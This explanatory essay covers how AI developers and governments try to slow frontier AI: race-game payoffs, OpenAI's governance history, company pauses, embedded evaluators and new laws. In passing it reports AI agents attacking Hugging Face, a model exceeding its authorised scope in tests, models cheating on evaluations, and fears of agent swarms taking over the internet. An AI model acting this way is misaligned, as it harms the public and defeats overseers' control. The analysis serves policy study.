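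AI developers have faced both halves of the dilemma. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the Future of Life Institute's 2023 request for a pause came too early. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that the models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so studying their risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 he wanted the industry to slow down, but much more money depended on the industry by then. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the industry attracted $366 billion in venture capital to California in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. California therefore has a financial interest in the growth of the companies it regulates.

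Legislatures are also slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree.

Collingridge advised people to keep technologies easy to correct so that they could respond to bad effects when these appeared, because he didn't expect better forecasts to solve the problem. OpenAI could still respond in this way with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it planned to release in October 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, and OpenAI shelved it before any customer depended on it.

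### Slowing down only if others do

A company that slows down alone may lose customers, investors and staff to its rivals. The table shows this choice for two developers, A and B, using invented numbers. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both do best if both slow down, because they avoid a disaster and neither loses ground. But if B races, A prefers to race too, since a payoff of 2 is better than 0. A's choice therefore depends on how much it trusts B. If A thinks B will slow down with probability p, A's expected payoff is 4p from slowing down and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from racing. Slowing down is better only if p is above two thirds.

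More competitors make this harder. Suppose A has four rivals, each independently 90% likely to slow down, and one that keeps racing is enough to spoil the result. The chance that all four slow down is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which is just too low.

Inspections might be enough to stop the race in this game, because they would let each company see that the others had slowed down. If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, A does better by racing, whatever B does, and will slow down only if someone penalises racing. Executives usually describe the first game in public, but a company that is about to sell shares to investors may be playing the second.

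OpenAI's experience fits neither version exactly. According to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, said that pausing in September really set it back against its competitors, and that they decided to pause without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) adds that they gave this setback as a reason for common standards. But OpenAI's agents had just attacked another company, and carrying on could have brought more attacks and lawsuits, so slowing down alone was probably better for OpenAI than the zero in the table.

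### What OpenAI's founders put in place

OpenAI is the clearest test of whether donors can steer a developer from within. Musk, Altman, Brockman and others founded it in 2015 as a non-profit, so that no shareholder could press it to put profit before its mission. Its 2018 charter promised that if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and help it.

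Musk left in 2018. The next year OpenAI created a for-profit arm to raise the billions it needed for computers. The first investors could earn at most 100 times their money, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. The non-profit's board controlled the new arm and could dismiss its chief executive.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who made the decision, had worked for Open Philanthropy, which had once received a board seat with its grant to OpenAI. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors left the board.

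The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but they couldn't make the staff stay. Many employees owned a stake in the company and stood to lose money if it collapsed. Without them and Microsoft's computers, the board would have controlled very little.

OpenAI proposed in 2024 to free its business from the non-profit's control. It gave up that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who enforce charity law. In October 2025 it turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders, and removed the cap on returns. According to University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, Microsoft holds 27% and other investors and employees hold 47%, which leaves 26% for the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation appoints the company's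 board, but the article describes OpenAI in practice as "a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder".

The two states obtained some safeguards in return. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) lists commitments to use charitable assets for their intended purpose and to prioritise safety. Under the terms Delaware accepted, a committee of the Foundation can halt a model's release, and the company's directors may not consider shareholders' profits when deciding safety questions.

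Musk went to court to undo the change. Michigan Public (2026) reports that he wanted to remove Altman and Brockman, dismantle the for-profit company and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion to the non-profit. OpenAI's lawyer argued that his donations were unconditional. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. Claims about competition are still pending and the court has appointed a mediator, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*. The lesson for other donors is to put conditions in writing and to sue promptly if the recipient breaks them.

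Few of the safeguards that OpenAI's founders set up have held. The cap on returns is gone, and the board's power to dismiss the chief executive failed the one time it mattered. No public event has yet tested the promise to help a rival. The non-profit kept formal control largely because state officials could enforce charity law, which was not designed for AI.

Rob Bonta, the California attorney general who obtained the concessions, sued OpenAI about a year later over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names as defendants both the company and the Foundation that is supposed to keep it to its mission. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he wants a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from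 the risky ones. OpenAI says it has since strengthened its safeguards and will keep working with his office. If the allegations are true, the promise to prioritise safety had little effect inside the company in its first year.

### Promises to pause

Outsiders have even less control over a company's own promises. In 2023 Anthropic pledged to pause training if its safeguards fell behind the dangers of its models. The policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause on those grounds if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, which is when pausing would most damage its competitive position.

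Yet both leading companies slowed some of their work that year. In August, the month of OpenAI's two-week pause, Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI went further and suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models while it worked on safety and security.

Anthropic then delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company postponed it by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. The company moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work but kept selling its existing models. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar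 el ritmo*, Anthropic also will not use a new model for research on the next model's capabilities during the first 14 days after training it.

OpenAI's pauses followed embarrassing incidents, which would have given any company reason to stop. Anthropic says no incident prompted its delay, so the delay is better evidence that a company will slow down as a precaution. But Anthropic can reverse the decision whenever it likes.

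### Who should set the pace?

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of AI companies, argued for slowing down, and Amodei adopted the title phrase in his September essay. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI development and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

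He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democracies help companies agree on standards and a pace, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. Government help matters because competition law can prevent rivals from agreeing to hold back a product. The evaluators matter to the race because they could tell each company whether the others were keeping their word.

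Altman endorsed the plan within hours and promised evaluators at OpenAI too. Musk also supported it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself, noting that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares. The White House adviser David Sacks opposed the proposed rules. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios article, quotes him calling the plan "regulatory capture", because large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small ones can't.

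Both objections have some force. If everyone slows down together, whoever is ahead stays ahead. But a rule that benefits the leader can also protect the public, and lawmakers can exempt small firms. Lawfare notes that California's and New York's laws on frontier AI apply many of their requirements only to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, although startups dispute that this spares them from the burden.

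### Inspectors inside the building

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators have to work inside the company, because a test of the finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it does such work, but the sequence of events supports it.

More than 100 researchers and others set out conditions for credible inspections in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). AI companies should not own or govern the evaluating organisation, payment should not depend on its findings, and evaluators should have full editorial control. If evaluators need the company's permission to publish, the company could prevent them from warning anyone about what they find, even if they have full access.

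On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo will examine whether models secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment.
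- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and publish what it finds.

The evaluators can see source code, training data and unfinished models, but only as each evaluation requires. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises the choice of organisations but objects that this is less than the employee-level access Altman promised in September. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that neither company has fully delivered such access, partly because both want to protect their intellectual property.

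This is progress, since a few months earlier OpenAI's outside investigators had six days to study an attack that was already over. But inspectors can report a broken promise only if the company has made one specific enough for them to tell whether it was kept.

### The proposals of 30 November

Amodei tried to turn his ideas into law on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines five principles: risk assessments, independent tests and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a general power to control the pace. Auditors could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, and regulators could stop training or release if safeguards hadn't kept up.

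The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. However quickly the models worked, a 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six. This rule is easier to write than a standard for safe behaviour because it doesn't require anyone to understand the models, but it doesn't ensure that a company learns anything while it waits.

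OpenAI published its own plan the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman propose limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each capability threshold. The first threshold would concern whether people can still monitor the model.

They suggest measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Lower is better: a model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, while a probability of one in five would give a perplexity of 5. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that different laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures. A model's reported capability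 could therefore stay below a limit while the model became much better at breaking into computers.

The plan doesn't settle who would enforce the limits. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. By then, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Ya Libnan reported no new laws and no real enforcement.

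Amodei still considers a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei explains neither why he believes this nor how he would discover he was wrong. The promise would be stronger if Anthropic said in advance which findings would make it stop.

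### What the rules demand

Some binding rules already exist. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself, order a company to withdraw a model from the market, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, while Illinois requires audits.

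The White House accord, which six technology companies signed on 29 September, is voluntary. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

| Rule | Binding? | What it mainly demands |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Yes | Evidence |
| Illinois's audit law | Yes | Evidence |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Disclosure |
| White House accord | No | Evidence, if companies keep their word |

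None of these requires a guarantee. A law that required proof of safety would in effect ban today's frontier models, because nobody can prove they are safe. Aguirre would accept such a ban for the most capable systems, but none of these governments has accepted one.

An audit can confirm that a company followed its safety plan without showing that the plan was good. The European rules mainly concern models on the European market, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models. Disclosure is weaker evidence than an audit, because a company can write one document for the regulator and work from another. Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of doing this in California, where it published a compliance framework alongside its own scaling policy. If he is right, the law risks producing the "paper safety" that engineers recognised in the Nimrod case.

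The voluntary accord had an effect, since OpenAI cited it as a reason for bringing in the four evaluators seven weeks later. However, it gives no one the power to punish a company that withdraws. The American government, which hosted the accord, was also sending the industry a mixed message, because that autumn it was defending its decision to blacklist Anthropic, which had tried to limit military uses of its model.

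### Has steering failed, or has it bought time?

The argument that steering has failed starts with OpenAI. Its founders feared a careless race to build AI, but the company helped to start one, and several employees who left, including Amodei, founded its strongest competitor. Ya Libnan reports that many employees at both companies now believe their most powerful internal models can't be released safely. A donor who gave money in 2015 to encourage caution could reasonably see this as the opposite of what they paid for.

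Supporters can answer that without those efforts, the same race might have had fewer safety researchers, no evaluators inside the laboratories and no pauses. Nobody can observe that alternative, so the next best evidence is a comparison between companies. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports one by the testing firm Gray Swan. OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. The figure was 50.9% for Grok 4.7, from Musk's company, and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

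These results suggest that some companies have learned to reduce cheating, at least in tests, but they don't show that donors caused the improvement. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute its first large grant, and Tallinn invested in DeepMind, so safety donors also had links to the companies with the worst results. OpenAI had the best result but was also responsible for the year's most serious incident.

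The pauses have gained little time so far. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and six weeks is about 12% of one year. One company's delay may also postpone a dangerous capability by less than the length of the delay. If Anthropic reaches some level of capability in mid-July instead of early June, but a rival reaches it in late June, the world has gained about three weeks.

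The evidence that steering works would be stronger if a company that had fallen behind stopped training because its evaluators found a danger, or if serious escapes became rarer even as companies ran more agents. Steering would look like a failure if companies resumed work over their evaluators' objections, or if the waiting periods disappeared as soon as a rival took the lead. Anthropic's pretraining, due to begin in January, offers an early test. If its internal evaluators think the safeguards are still too weak, outsiders need to know whether that would postpone the start again, and whether the evaluators would be free to tell them.
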